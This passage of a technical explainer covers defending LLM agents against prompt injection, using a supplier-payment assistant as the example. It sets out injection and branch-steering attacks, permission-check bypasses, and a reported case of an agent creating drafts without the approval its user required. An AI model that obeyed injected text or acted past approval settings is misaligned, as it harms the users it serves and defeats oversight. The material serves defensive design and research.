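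An extension called token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised in 2020, suits assistants that act for someone else. The application presents the clerk's token, and optionally one of its own, and asks for a new token for a particular service. The server can issue one with fewer rights and a shorter life. It can also choose between impersonation, in which the receiving service can't tell the assistant from the clerk, and delegation, in which the new token names both. Another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, adds structured limits such as a payee or an amount. Together they could produce this task token for the accounting assistant:

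```
subject    clerk 17                    the person it acts for
actor      supplier-mail assistant     the program that acts
audience   supplier records            the service meant to accept it
details    update_bank_details, supplier S, confirmed account number
expiry     ten minutes after issue
```

Delegation is the better choice here. With both names in the token, the supplier-record system can allow the clerk to do something herself and refuse the same request from her assistant. Having both names also helps anyone who later checks the logs to see who made a change.

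These limits work only if the receiving service enforces them. A supplier-record system that checks the expiry time but ignores the `details` line would accept this token for all 800 suppliers.

The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules also build on OAuth. An application must state which server it wants a token for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other. The server also must not pass the application's token on to another service. These rules prevent a dishonest server from collecting a token and using it elsewhere. However, authorization is optional in the protocol, and each server's developers decide how finely to divide its permissions. Servers that run on the user's machine generally take their credentials from local settings instead, which may well include a long-lived key with broad rights, much like the token at PocketOS.

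The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on the subject in February 2026, when its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. The centre asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents, limit their access and link their actions to the people they act for. It also proposed a project to demonstrate solutions using existing standards, including OAuth and the Model Context Protocol. That month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced a wider initiative on standards for agents. The concept paper sets no requirements, so a developer can use it as a list of questions but can't claim to comply with it.

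Even a token with narrow permissions doesn't show whether the clerk's request or the supplier's email led to the call, so the application still needs data labels or some other way to separate the two inside the agent.

### Do narrow permissions make assistants useless?

People value an assistant partly because they can ask it for things its developers didn't foresee. Giving it a separate token for each foreseen task limits such requests. The clerk might ask why a supplier's last three invoices were higher than usual, and the answer might require orders, contracts and old correspondence that no task token covers.

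Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that a system can repair itself only if it has enough agency, and argued that restricting agency in the name of safety makes it both less capable and less secure. He also pointed out that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it afresh on every run. He would rather invest in detecting failures quickly, finding their cause and adapting the system so that they don't recur.

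He is right that reviewers can't approve every sequence of calls beforehand, but limiting a credential doesn't require them to. The company only has to decide which operations the assistant may never perform, in any sequence. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which has a commercial interest in access control, argues in the same article that permissions can be deterministic even though the model isn't. Fast detection is valuable when someone can correct the mistake, but it would have been little help during the nine seconds at PocketOS, and it is little help once the recipient of a bank transfer has withdrawn the money.

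The PocketOS case also shows that a credential can be narrowed without affecting its owner's work. Crane wanted the token only for managing domains, so he didn't need its right to delete volumes. Companies can look for other unneeded rights by recording which operations an assistant performs over a few months, then withdraw the rights it didn't use. For legitimate but rare operations, such as closing the accounts at the end of the year, the application can issue a separate token when someone needs it.

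The objection is stronger for reading than for writing. An assistant that investigates invoices needs to read widely, and its developers can't easily predict which records will matter. They can give it broad read access while keeping its rights to change records narrow, which preserves much of its usefulness. But broad read access is safe only if the assistant can't send what it reads to outsiders, and searches and displayed images can both carry data out.

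Asking for additional access during a task is a sensible compromise, as long as a person or a fixed rule decides each request. If the clerk has to approve twenty requests a day, she may soon approve them without looking. The company would then have broad permissions again, and the clerk would have more work.

Some jobs need broad rights to make changes. If the company merges with another, the clerk might have to update the bank details of all 60 of her suppliers in an afternoon. Using a separate token for each supplier would be inconvenient, but a single token for all 60 would let one malicious email affect them all. The company would then have to rely on checking each proposed change against the account number someone had confirmed for that supplier.

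## Checking a proposed action in ordinary code

The code that compares a proposed bank change with the confirmed account number is a policy gate, which fills in the `permitted` line of the agent loop. A gate can allow a call, refuse it, change it or send it to a person. In a Microsoft example, a policy for outgoing email blanks out a tracking token and allows the rest of the message to be sent.

Security engineers call a component like this a reference monitor. It must provide complete mediation, be protected from changes by the program it controls, and be small enough to test thoroughly. A policy gate can be very small, but protecting it takes some work. If an agent has a shell, its developers have to keep the gate's code and policy files where the agent can't write to them, or a single generated command could switch the gate off.

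A gate can block an action even when the model doesn't follow the rules in its prompt. Microsoft compared coded policies with prompt rules in a test of its own policy software. Agents broke authorization rules in 8% of cases with no protection, 6% with a defensive prompt and 0% with a coded policy. The policy appears to target the same violations that the test counted, so the 0% result mostly confirms that the code works.

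### Five checks in order

A gate can start with the cheapest check and finish with the one that needs the most information:

1. **Does the output parse?** A call that breaks off halfway through an account number fails here, and the gate shouldn't guess the missing digits.
2. **Do the types fit?** A call fails if the invoice number is missing or the amount is a word.
3. **Is the operation allowed for this user and task?** The gate takes the clerk's identity from her login and the task from the application's records. If she asked only for a summary, `schedule_payment` fails.
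4. **Are these argument values allowed?** If the clerk may schedule payments of up to 10,000 euros, a payment of 12,000 fails.
5. **Does the current state permit it?** The company may have paid the invoice yesterday.

Parsing and type checks show that a call is well-formed. Whether it is authorized depends on the user, the values in the call and the state of the company's records.

The gate also has to get its facts from somewhere other than the model. If `update_bank_details` had a field called `confirmed_by_phone` and the gate relied on it, a thief would only have to get the model to fill in "true".

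In *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) measured how much different checks contribute to blocking unsafe tool calls. They replayed sequences of calls with simulated tools and no model, made 20% of the eligible calls unsafe or invalid, and added faults such as timeouts. Over 225 runs, type checks blocked none of the unsafe calls, and adding a list of permitted tools didn't help. Limits on arguments, together with budgets for calls and retries, blocked 59.7%. Approvals and redaction raised that to 68.1%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

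The zero for type checks is odd, because the injected errors included a timeout with the value "fast", which a type check should reject. The general result is still plausible, since a path to the wrong folder is still valid text. The share of tasks completed fell from 35.6% with no policy to 6.7% with the strictest one. The drop would probably be smaller for a real agent, because a model, unlike a replayed script, can try a permitted alternative after a refusal.

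### A policy for supplier payments

Suppose `schedule_payment` takes a supplier, an invoice number and an amount. A short policy might look like this:

```
schedule_payment(supplier, invoice, amount):
    refuse     unless supplier is in the supplier records
    refuse     unless invoice is approved, unpaid and from this supplier
    refuse     unless amount = the amount on the approved invoice
    escalate   if the supplier's bank details changed in the last 30 days
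    allow      otherwise
```

To escalate is to hold the call until a clerk has decided. Here are three proposals for supplier S, which has an approved invoice, number 311, for 4,200 euros:

| Proposed call | Last change to S's bank details | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pay S 4,200 euros for invoice 311 | Two years ago | Allow |
| Pay S 42,000 euros for invoice 311 | Two years ago | Refuse, because the amount is wrong |
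| Pay S 4,200 euros for invoice 311 | Yesterday | Escalate |

All three calls are well-formed, and the one the gate allows is identical to the one it escalates, so inspecting the model's output can't tell them apart. The gate has to look up the date of the last change immediately before the payment runs. If one output contains both `update_bank_details` and `schedule_payment`, and the gate checks both before running either, it will read the old date and allow the payment.

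The 30-day rule can miss a supplier that invoices once a quarter, because its next payment may not be due until the 30 days have passed, and then nobody reviews the new account. Escalating the first payment to any new account would cover that case. `update_bank_details` still needs its own check for a recorded phone confirmation.

Developers can write these rules in established policy languages such as Rego and Cedar, which are used to make authorization decisions from structured data. Microsoft points out that these languages have no built-in concept of an agent loop, so the developer still has to decide when to check the policy and which facts to supply.

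### Values from a trusted source that nobody requested

Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to send a price query to "Müller", and the supplier records contain both Müller Print and Müller Logistics. The model picks the wrong one, and one supplier's prices go to another. This happens without an attacker. The address comes from the company's own records, so a rule that only requires addresses to come from a trusted source would accept it.

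Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, call such a value "trusted-but-unauthorized". In their example, a user asks an agent to send a summary to her manager, but the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. Their system, IntentFlow, concentrates on authority-bearing arguments, which determine whom or what a call reaches, such as a recipient or a file path. The body of an email is not authority-bearing.

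IntentFlow first has a small model turn the user's request into an intent contract, a list of the action and the recipients, paths or other targets that the user authorized. The model sees only the request, so text in a retrieved document can't influence the contract. Ordinary code then traces each argument in the proposed call to its source and applies this definition:

```
safe(v, a)  =  IntentAuthorizes(v, a, I)  and  ProvenanceAllowed(v, role(a), P)

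v   the value           I   the intent contract
a   the argument        P   the rules on permitted sources
```

In 50 test cases, a call contained a value that came from a trusted source but that the user had not requested. A check of sources alone let all 50 calls run. IntentFlow blocked all 50, as did a stricter check that required each value to appear word for word in the request. However, the stricter check also rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks because users had written phrases like "my manager" instead of the exact value. IntentFlow completed all 50 legitimate tasks by looking up such phrases in a directory that the researchers had compiled by hand.

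In a larger test of 200 attacks, IntentFlow stopped all 134 that changed an authority-bearing argument. Twenty-four of the other attacks succeeded, all by putting harmful text into content such as an email subject or a file. An attacker can therefore still get a phishing message sent to the right person.

These results depend on correct intent contracts, which the researchers supplied for the main tests, and on correct labels for authority-bearing arguments, which they assigned by hand. When software had to infer the labels for 150 arguments from other companies' connectors, it missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones, which would then have skipped the strict check. Repeating 400 tasks with model-written contracts changed no decisions, but Ameur and colleagues caution that contracts for their benchmark aren't hard to write.

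This method works best for specific requests. "Pay everything due this week" doesn't name a supplier, so the contract has no payee to compare with the proposed call. The gate could require the clerk to confirm every payee, which would defeat the purpose, or it could treat the list of approved invoices as a record of what the company wants paid. For batch jobs like this, most of the checking relies on the payment policy.

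### Type-checking a program before it runs

Some agents write a short program that makes several tool calls and computes with the results. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) propose checking the whole program before any of it runs. They use Haskell, where a program's type shows both what kind of value it returns and what effects it can have. If the developer asks for a program of type `Int`, the model has to supply one that only computes a whole number. A program that also deletes files has a different type, so the type checker rejects it.

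Developers can define narrower types for their own rules. The accounting team might offer generated programs these two functions, where `::` means "has the type":

```
findConfirmation   :: SupplierId   -> Accounting Confirmation
updateBankDetails  :: Confirmation -> Accounting ()
```

A `Confirmation` holds a supplier and the account number that a clerk confirmed by phone. Generated code can't construct one and must call `findConfirmation`, which reads the company's records and fails if there is no confirmation. A program that passes an account number straight from an email to `updateBankDetails` doesn't type-check.

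Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the language guarantees for all well-typed programs also holds for programs that call agents, as long as the generated code has to pass the type checker first. The surrounding application has to be in the same language too, which is a considerable demand on a company whose software is in Python or Java. Their three case studies test the method, called language-based agent control, on different rules:

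- **Sources of data.** An agent compiling bibliographies could write only entries fetched from DBLP, a computer science database. None of its 925 citations had invented details, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search. A genuine entry for an irrelevant paper would still pass.
- **Access to files.** A program needs a special value of type `Path` to open a file, and can only narrow the paths it receives. Some of this checking happens at run time, since a link inside a permitted folder can lead outside it.
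- **Information flow.** The researchers used an existing Haskell library to track labels on data, also at run time.

The researchers tested the information-flow version on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Four 2026 models resisted every ordinary injection even without the policies, so they simulated a worse attack by forcing the part of the agent that read the malicious text to follow it. Without policies, between 16% and 42% of the injections then succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none succeeded in 2,940 runs.

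The policies also stopped legitimate work. When there was no attack, the models completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks with policies and 14 to 18 without. Type errors caused little of this loss, because the model could correct its program and try again. Only 7 of 2,688 runs used up their retries.

### Generated text in a browser, database or shell

Even an authorized call can do damage if the receiving program treats part of an argument as a command. OWASP (2026) calls this improper output handling. Developers already know the remedies from handling text that users type into forms, but they may forget to apply them to a model's output because it seems to come from their own application.

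| Destination | What can go wrong | Safe handling |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | The browser runs a script hidden in a summary | Encode special characters, so that `<` becomes `&lt;` and the browser displays it as text |
| Database | A quotation mark in a supplier's name ends the value, and the database runs the rest as a command | Use a parameterised query, which sends the command and the values separately |
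| Shell | A semicolon in a file name starts a second command | Start a fixed program directly and pass it each argument separately, with no shell in between |

The right encoding depends on where the text goes, since a web address needs different treatment from a paragraph. Encoding everything would break any formatting the application has to show, so the usual solution is a sanitiser that keeps only a short list of harmless elements and removes remote images. When starting a program directly, the developer also has to make sure the program doesn't treat a value that begins with a hyphen as an option.

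Parameterised queries protect a command that the developer wrote. They don't help when the model writes the whole query, for instance to find out why a supplier's invoices have gone up. In that case, the database login should have read-only access, and the gate can parse the query and check its structure. IntentFlow does this for SQL, the standard database language. It rejects commands that change data or tables and queries with a second query attached. With these checks, none of 34 attacks through SQL queries succeeded, while 24 succeeded against a version without them.

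Shell commands are harder to inspect because the same command can be written in many ways. Sigdel and Baral's sample policy searches for `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, but `rm -fr` does the same thing and doesn't match. Zhou and colleagues describe a fault in Claude Code in March 2026, when the permission check covered only the first part of a chained command. They also note that an agent can call Python from the shell to open a forbidden file, and a check on shell commands can't detect what the Python code does. If an agent needs a shell, the developer is better off restricting what the running command can access.

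### The Agent Control Standard

A company that uses several agent frameworks has to connect its gate to each one. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is meant to let the same policies work across all of them by defining the points at which a framework must consult a gate. The standard calls the gate a "Guardian Agent", although it can be ordinary code with no model.

The May 2026 draft of Agent Control Standard version 0.1.0 defines 16 points in a session where a gate can check an agent's activity. They include the moments before and after a tool call, before the agent compacts its context, and when it saves something to memory. The gate can return "allow", "deny", "modify", "ask" or "defer". A denial after a tool has run can't reverse a payment, but it can keep a sensitive record out of the model's context. Recording where each piece of data came from is optional, so a framework could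 meet the basic standard without giving the gate enough information for label checks.

The Agent Control Standard project launched in May under an open-source licence, and OWASP announced in September that it had taken over the standard. The standard is at an early stage. In July, its repository's introduction described version 0.1 as a public preview. The project's plan scheduled a sample gate for version 1 and support for denying and modifying calls within the Model Context Protocol itself for version 3.

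A gate is easy to get wrong. *Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations* (bar-capsule, 2026) proposed code connecting three agent frameworks to a sample gate, with 40 passing tests. A reviewer found that the messages didn't follow the standard's format. The tests missed this because the sample gate had the same error. In two of the frameworks, the code let an action run when it didn't recognise a reply, such as a misspelt "deny". The sample gate also let agents start subagents by default. bar-capsule then corrected these faults and added tests against the official format.

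The corrected code still lets an action run if the gate doesn't respond, because that is the standard's default. It records the event, and developers can choose to block the action instead. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a separate project with the same initials, blocks the action when an error occurs. Letting the action run may be reasonable for an assistant that only looks up exchange rates, but a payment should wait, because otherwise anyone who can crash the gate can bypass it.

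### Keeping the rules up to date

Someone has to write a rule for every tool and revise it when the business changes. If a company starts paying deposits before it receives an invoice, a rule that requires an invoice will block every deposit, and a manager may have the rule removed instead of revised. Blocking any tool that has no rule at least exposes missing rules, because staff will complain that the new feature doesn't work.

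A developer can test a revised policy by running last year's payments through it and seeing which decisions change, but this won't reveal a rule that nobody thought to write.

A series of permitted steps can also produce a forbidden result. Suppose the assistant has a tool for updating suppliers' phone numbers, which nobody considers risky enough for a strict rule. A thief emails a request to change a supplier's phone number, and the gate allows it. A month later, the thief emails again to request a new bank account. The clerk phones the number on file, the thief answers and confirms the account, and the gate allows the change because the required confirmation is on record.

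A gate that records earlier actions could catch this by escalating any change of bank details that follows a recent change of phone number. *Tether* (2026) presents one attempt at such a gate, a policy engine that tracks state across an agent's actions, with machine-checked proofs about the engine itself. The proofs can't supply the missing rule, so somebody at the company still has to realise that the phone number has become part of the payment process.

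## Keeping untrusted text away from the choice of action

A policy gate checks a call after a model has proposed it, and by then the model may have read an attacker's email. If no rule forbids the call, it runs. Developers can instead design the application so that the email never reaches the model that chooses the actions. An instruction injected in the email then can't add a call, even one that nobody foresaw.

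The guiding principle of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action. This requires a design that keeps the text away from the choice of action. A model that resists nearly every injection doesn't satisfy the principle. In a commentary on their paper, Willison assumes that anyone who can get text into a model's context controls everything the model does next, including its tool calls. On that assumption, no model should both read supplier mail and be able to change bank details.

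### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for building such applications. All of them deliberately give up some tasks.

| Pattern | Who reads untrusted text | Who chooses the calls | What passes between them | What an injection can still alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | No model | A model, from a fixed list | Nothing | Nothing, unless it is in the user's request |
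| Plan then execute | A model that fills in the plan's blanks | A model, before it reads anything untrusted | Text for the blanks | The content of planned calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model for each document, without tools | Code or another model that combines the results | A yes or no, a number or a category | The result for its own document |
| Dual model | A "quarantined" model without tools | A "privileged" model | Restricted answers, or names that stand for hidden values | The answers and the hidden values |
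| Code then execute | Quarantined models that a program calls | A model that writes the program beforehand | The program's variables | The variables, and any branch that depends on them |
| Context minimisation | A model that translates the user's request | The same model | A fixed form such as a database query | The query, but not the wording of the reply |

With an action selector, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the result. A customer-service model, for example, might choose between showing a link to the last order and pointing the customer to the password settings.

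With plan-then-execute, an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss first commits to two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can then change the message but not its recipient. The protection is weaker when the planned tools are flexible. If a file assistant commits to one command that finds files and another that moves them, an injected instruction can still make it find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

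In the map-reduce example, an agent looks for this month's invoices, and a separate model reads each file and answers yes or no. A malicious file can cause the model to count it as an invoice, which its author could also achieve by writing a fake invoice, but it can't change how the agent treats the other files.

Code then execute takes the dual model further. Before anything reads untrusted data, a model writes the whole task as a program, which for a receipt to supplier S might be:

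```
mail  = read_mail(from = S)
reply = quarantined_model("Draft a receipt for this message", mail)
save_draft(to = S, body = reply)
```

Context minimisation defends against a different attacker, the user. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot for the price of a car and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The application turns the request into a database query, deletes the customer's words from the context, and then has the model present the results.

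### The supplier mail under three patterns

With an action selector, the clerk types "pay invoice 311" and the model picks `schedule_payment` with that number. The assistant can open new mail on her screen but can't summarise it, because no model reads the mail. A thief therefore can't influence the model by sending an email, and would have to persuade the clerk instead.

With plan then execute, she can ask for a summary and a polite receipt to S. The thief can distort both texts but can't add a payment. But if she asks the assistant to enter S's new account, the plan contains `update_bank_details` with a blank for the number, and the assistant fills it in from the thief's email. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a study of types of injection, warns of the same problem with planned payments. *PlanGuard* (2026), which presents a defence that compares an agent's calls with those of an isolated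 planner, acknowledges a similar gap. Given the request "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can confirm that the agent should make a payment, but not the amount or the recipient.

The dual model can treat each message differently. The quarantined model sorts the mail into invoices, changes of account, questions and everything else. The privileged model receives only the category and a supplier number that code has looked up. It files the invoices, saves a draft reply to each question, and opens a task for the clerk when a supplier reports a new account. The thief can influence the category, but a message sorted as a change of account leads to the phone call he wants to avoid, and one sorted as a question produces only a draft reply.

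| Clerk's request | Action selector | Plan then execute | Dual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay invoice 311 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise the new mail | No | Yes, but the mail can distort the summary | Yes, with the same weakness |
| Open a task for each change of account | No | Not with a fixed list of calls | Yes, but the mail can cause a false or missing task |
| Enter the account that S has sent | Only if she types the number | Yes, including a thief's number | Yes, including a thief's number |

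None of the three designs makes the last request safe, so `update_bank_details` still needs a gate that looks for a recorded phone confirmation.

### Planning with values the model can't read

A model can plan with text it never sees if ordinary code handles the text. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed this arrangement, and Costa and colleagues specify it step by step. When a tool returns a result, code stores it under a new name and puts only the name into the planning model's context. The model can use that name as an argument in a later call, and code replaces it with the stored value just before the call runs:

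```
planner requests                             planner sees
read_mail(from: S)                           #mail_0
query_llm("Draft a receipt", #mail_0)        #draft_0
save_draft(to: S, body: #draft_0)            "saved"
```

Here `query_llm` gives the hidden mail to a quarantined model and stores the model's answer under another name. FIDES, the agent built by Costa and colleagues, hides a value only if it would make the context's label more restrictive, so the planner can still read trusted dates and amounts.

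Hiding the email from the step that chooses the tool and recipient protects those choices, but not the text of the draft. If the reply goes to a colleague, an attacker might use it to request approval for something or to pass a prompt injection to the colleague's own assistant.

Sometimes the planner needs information from the hidden text. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks an assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The planner queries the quarantined model for a yes or no, reads that answer, and passes on the event's details as another hidden value. A yes or no is too short to carry an injected instruction. FIDES can record the answer's type in the answer's label, so a policy can let a yes or no influence an action while refusing free text.

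The safety of short text is harder to judge. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could see function names from untrusted documentation if each name had at most 30 characters. In his commentary on their paper, Willison wonders whether that is safe, and makes up a function name containing an instruction to run a deletion command "for compliance". His concern is reasonable. Where the task permits it, a fixed list of choices is safer than a length limit.

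### When the email decides the next step

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final answer solve it whatever the data contains. If D is the set of possible states of the data, and S(d) is the set of action sequences that solve the task in state d, the condition is:

```
⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅      (over all d in D)
```

All other tasks are data-dependent. They make up 5% of workspace tasks and 10% of travel tasks in AgentDojo, but 43.8% of banking tasks and 42.9% of Slack tasks.

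Suppose supplier S sends a mail with a to-do list:

1. Send us a list of our unpaid invoices.
2. Correct the delivery address on order 88.
3. Enter our new bank account.

Willison's 2023 proposal opens with a request to copy the action items from an email into a to-do list. This task is data-independent because the same calls work for any email: read it, have a quarantined model extract the items, and add the hidden text to the list. Carrying out the items is data-dependent because the calls vary with the list. S's list requires a search, a reply and two record changes, and tomorrow's may require none of these.

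The quarantined model could match each item to a menu of permitted jobs and show the planner only the matches. The agent could then work through the list, but the email's contents would determine which consequential actions it takes. A thief can write item 3 as easily as the supplier can, and hiding the wording from the planner doesn't help when the harmful item looks like ordinary business.

A program written in advance has a similar weakness wherever it branches on outside content. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, studied agents that operate graphical interfaces. Their attacks made a harmful branch of the approved plan look like the right one, without containing explicit instructions. On 74 shared test configurations, 90.5% of attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent loop and 87.8% against a dual-model design,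 so isolation made almost no difference. When Zingrillo and colleagues limited in advance which values and destinations each branch could use, no attack succeeded, and the agent kept 97% of its usefulness on harmless tasks.

Many branches don't give an attacker this opening because they depend only on values inside the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that this was true of 79.4% of the branches in such plans.

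The system in *Trident* (2026) also limits in advance what outside content can determine. In its main example, a manager has forwarded a caterer's email, and the user asks the agent to handle the email's request. Trident uses three models. One plans without reading untrusted text, one reads that text but has no tools, and one writes a policy from the user's request before the email is opened. The policy permits one payment of up to 5,000 dollars, to an account in the company's own vendor records. The email can determine which vendor on file gets the money and how much, up to the cap, but it can't supply an account number.

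Trident also measures how much untrusted content can steer the planner. An answer chosen from *k* possibilities uses log₂ *k* bits, so a yes or no uses one bit and a choice among eight categories uses three. With a budget of β bits for answers and σ bits for signals such as "call denied", an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action, if everything else stays the same. This bound is correct but loose, since the median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers alone, and 19 bits already allow 524,288 courses of action. The budgets never stopped anything in the main tests, so the protection there came from hiding untrusted text from the planner, policies and user review.

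The tests used 45 new tasks. In 43 of them, part of the plan depended on untrusted content. With GPT-4.1 and no attack, Trident completed 60.7% of runs. CaMeL, which uses the code-then-execute pattern, completed 7.4%, and FIDES without approvals completed 4.4%. CaMeL let no attacks through, but in 574 of its 1,215 runs it denied a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data.

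Trident's results were weaker on the 18 tasks in which the content determined which actions to take. Under attack, it completed 22.0% to 41.4% of those runs, depending on the model. The researchers deliberately used older models that fall for ordinary injections, so the rates for current models may differ.

Some values can come only from the untrusted source. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) gives the example of finding the software repository that provides a certain function. An agent can check this only against the repository itself, so treating the repository as untrusted would make the task impossible.

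### Comparison with an agent that never obeys outsiders

Judging whether a design leaks data is hard when the agent is supposed to disclose some of it. A classical rule called noninterference requires that private data not affect anything an outsider receives. This would rule out an assistant that sends the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, even if the user wants that.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proposes a comparison instead. The agent has a fixed plan and a monitor, which is a policy gate that keeps track of the tools the agent may use. A reference agent has the same plan and the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if the reference could leak everything the agent leaks:

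```
leak:     two runs with different secrets and the same attacker input,
          in which the attacker observes different things

secure:   for every leak of the real agent, the reference agent has
          a leak between the same two secrets, perhaps on other input
```

Suppose an email that isn't a meeting request says "send your calendar", and the assistant does. The sender could have obtained the calendar by asking for a meeting, so this isn't a new leak. But if the email also asks for a password reset code and the assistant sends it, the assistant fails the test, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

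The test considers which secrets an attacker can tell apart, not how much the attacker learns at once. Suppose a reference agent lets a stranger guess a code once and replies "right" or "wrong". If an injection makes the real agent reveal the whole code, the real agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two codes there is a guess that would have distinguished them through the reference agent. Dongol also defines a stricter version of the test, which the real agent would fail.

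The main result is the fence theorem. A fence is a rule in the monitor that withdraws tools when the agent reads untrusted text. Dongol proves that if the monitor withdraws every tool an injection can call at the first untrusted read, and never gives any of them back, every plan is relatively secure. The theorem also meets the stricter version of the test. It assumes the following:

- Each injection is a single tool call. The model may obey at any point, but on a schedule that doesn't depend on the secrets or the monitor's answers.
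- Trusted code runs the plan, and the model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing, the monitor's refusals or the agent's internal steps.
- The attacker can't write to any source that the plan treats as trusted, and a new session erases everything the model retained from untrusted text.

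Real products can break these assumptions. If an application loads images when it displays an answer, the image requests give the attacker something else to observe, as in the EchoLeak attack. An assistant with long-term memory may also carry an injection into the next session.

Three examples show why the timing of the fence matters. Here they are for an assistant that reads a supplier's mail and a confidential price list, and has a tool for sending replies:

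```
late      read mail       →  read price list  →  withdraw send
middle    read mail       →  withdraw send    →  read price list
early     withdraw send   →  read mail        →  read price list
```

With the late fence, an injected call can send the price list before the tool disappears. The middle fence protects the price list, but the agent can still send anything already in its memory, such as data from an earlier session, between reading the mail and losing the tool. Only the early fence prevents both leaks. Dongol adapted the idea from research on processors that execute instructions ahead of time, where a barrier just before the leaking instruction is enough. But an injection can add its own leaking call, so the fence has to take effect no later than the first untrusted read.

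An assistant that processes one message after another needs its sending tool back for each new request. If the monitor returns the tool while an old email is still in the context, the leak becomes possible again. The version of the theorem for such loops therefore assumes that the monitor returns tools only at the start of a fresh session and that the model eventually stops obeying injections.

The dual model doesn't pass the test by itself. In one of Dongol's examples, a quarantined model drafts a reply using the user's private notes and an attacker's email. An injection in the email makes the model quote the notes, and a later step in the plan sends the reply to the attacker. Labels on the data prevent this, but they also block a legitimate reply because it draws on the same notes.

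### Cases outside the proofs

The theorem's largest exclusion is any agent whose model chooses every call, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent to compare it with. The exclusion covers the basic agent loop, including the accounting assistant as its developers first built it. Developers would have to redesign such an assistant before the theorem applied to it.

Dongol also leaves out attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything. An agent could send 4,200 euros to a thief without revealing a secret, and so still be relatively secure. A fence that withdraws `schedule_payment` would still block an injected payment, but it wouldn't help if the plan's own payment call received a false account number.

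The theorem also does not cover an injection that acts as a small program and changes a stored value that the plan later sends. Dongol proves a separate result for that case, which holds only if the application discards the injected program's changes. The formal model excludes mistakes in the plan and tools whose replies depend on the query, such as a search engine the attacker runs.

Relative security also doesn't measure usefulness. A monitor that refuses every call counts as secure, because the reference agent is equally unable to do anything. If the clerk wants the assistant to read a message and send a reply, a monitor that blocks sending is secure but prevents the assistant from replying.

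### Is the lost usefulness worth it?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of models, so they recommend building agents for specific applications. They expect an email assistant to lose little from this, because untrusted text should rarely determine which actions it takes or in what order. *Trident* assumes that agents are most useful when untrusted text does determine this. Each view seems reasonable for some jobs. An agent that acknowledges receipt of invoices can follow the same plan for every email, but one that clears an inbox needs a new plan for each. Benchmarks can't show which kind of job is more common, because researchers choose the tasks.

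It can be reasonable to let a general-purpose agent read everything and have a person approve its actions. In the *Trident* tests, FIDES with approvals took much this approach. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, its planner read free text derived from untrusted data in 90% of runs, and it completed 75.2% of runs under attack, compared with 64.4% for Trident. When the researchers approved every request automatically, 6.0% of attacks succeeded against FIDES and 3.4% against Trident. Many companies would accept that difference for a feature that sorts mail, especially as newer models resist more injections. Trident also cost 10 to 24 cents per run, while an agent with no defence cost at most 4.5 cents.

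Payments are different, because attackers can keep trying and one success can cost more than months of saved work.

The loss of usefulness may shrink as models improve. In a sample of 48 failed Trident runs, only one failed because the planner needed text that the system had hidden. In 27 others, the planner picked the wrong record, value or tool, which a better model might avoid.

A company can also divide the work between two agents. A general-purpose agent can only read and report to the clerk, while an isolated agent handles payments and accepts only an invoice number from her. The clerk would still have to give some instructions herself, because if she types only "do what this email says", software can't use her request to distinguish what she wants from what a thief has written.

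## Human approval

When software can't tell what the clerk wants from what a thief has written, the application can ask her. It holds the proposed call, shows it to her, and runs it only if she agrees. This should turn a call such as `update_bank_details` from acting output into advisory output, but only if four premises hold:

1. The reviewer sees the action that the application is about to take.
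2. The action that runs is the one she approved.
3. She understands what it will lead to.
4. She has the time to refuse it and a reason to.

If one of these assumptions is false, the approver still clicks the button, but her click may not control the effect. Research from 2026 gives reasons to doubt each assumption.

### What the reviewer sees

An agent sometimes acts without asking the user, even when the user has chosen to require approval. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June. The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". It created an email draft without asking when "Needs approval" was selected, and the browser's record of the call was tagged as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner conclude that a model sometimes reviewed calls in the user's place. Users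 could prevent this only by blocking the tool.

An approval prompt may explain very little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compared the approval designs of commercial agents as of April. Some agents asked whether to allow an action but gave no context. Claude Code showed the raw command, which helps programmers but few other people. The most informative displays, such as a before-and-after view of a changed file, came with the less common kinds of approval.

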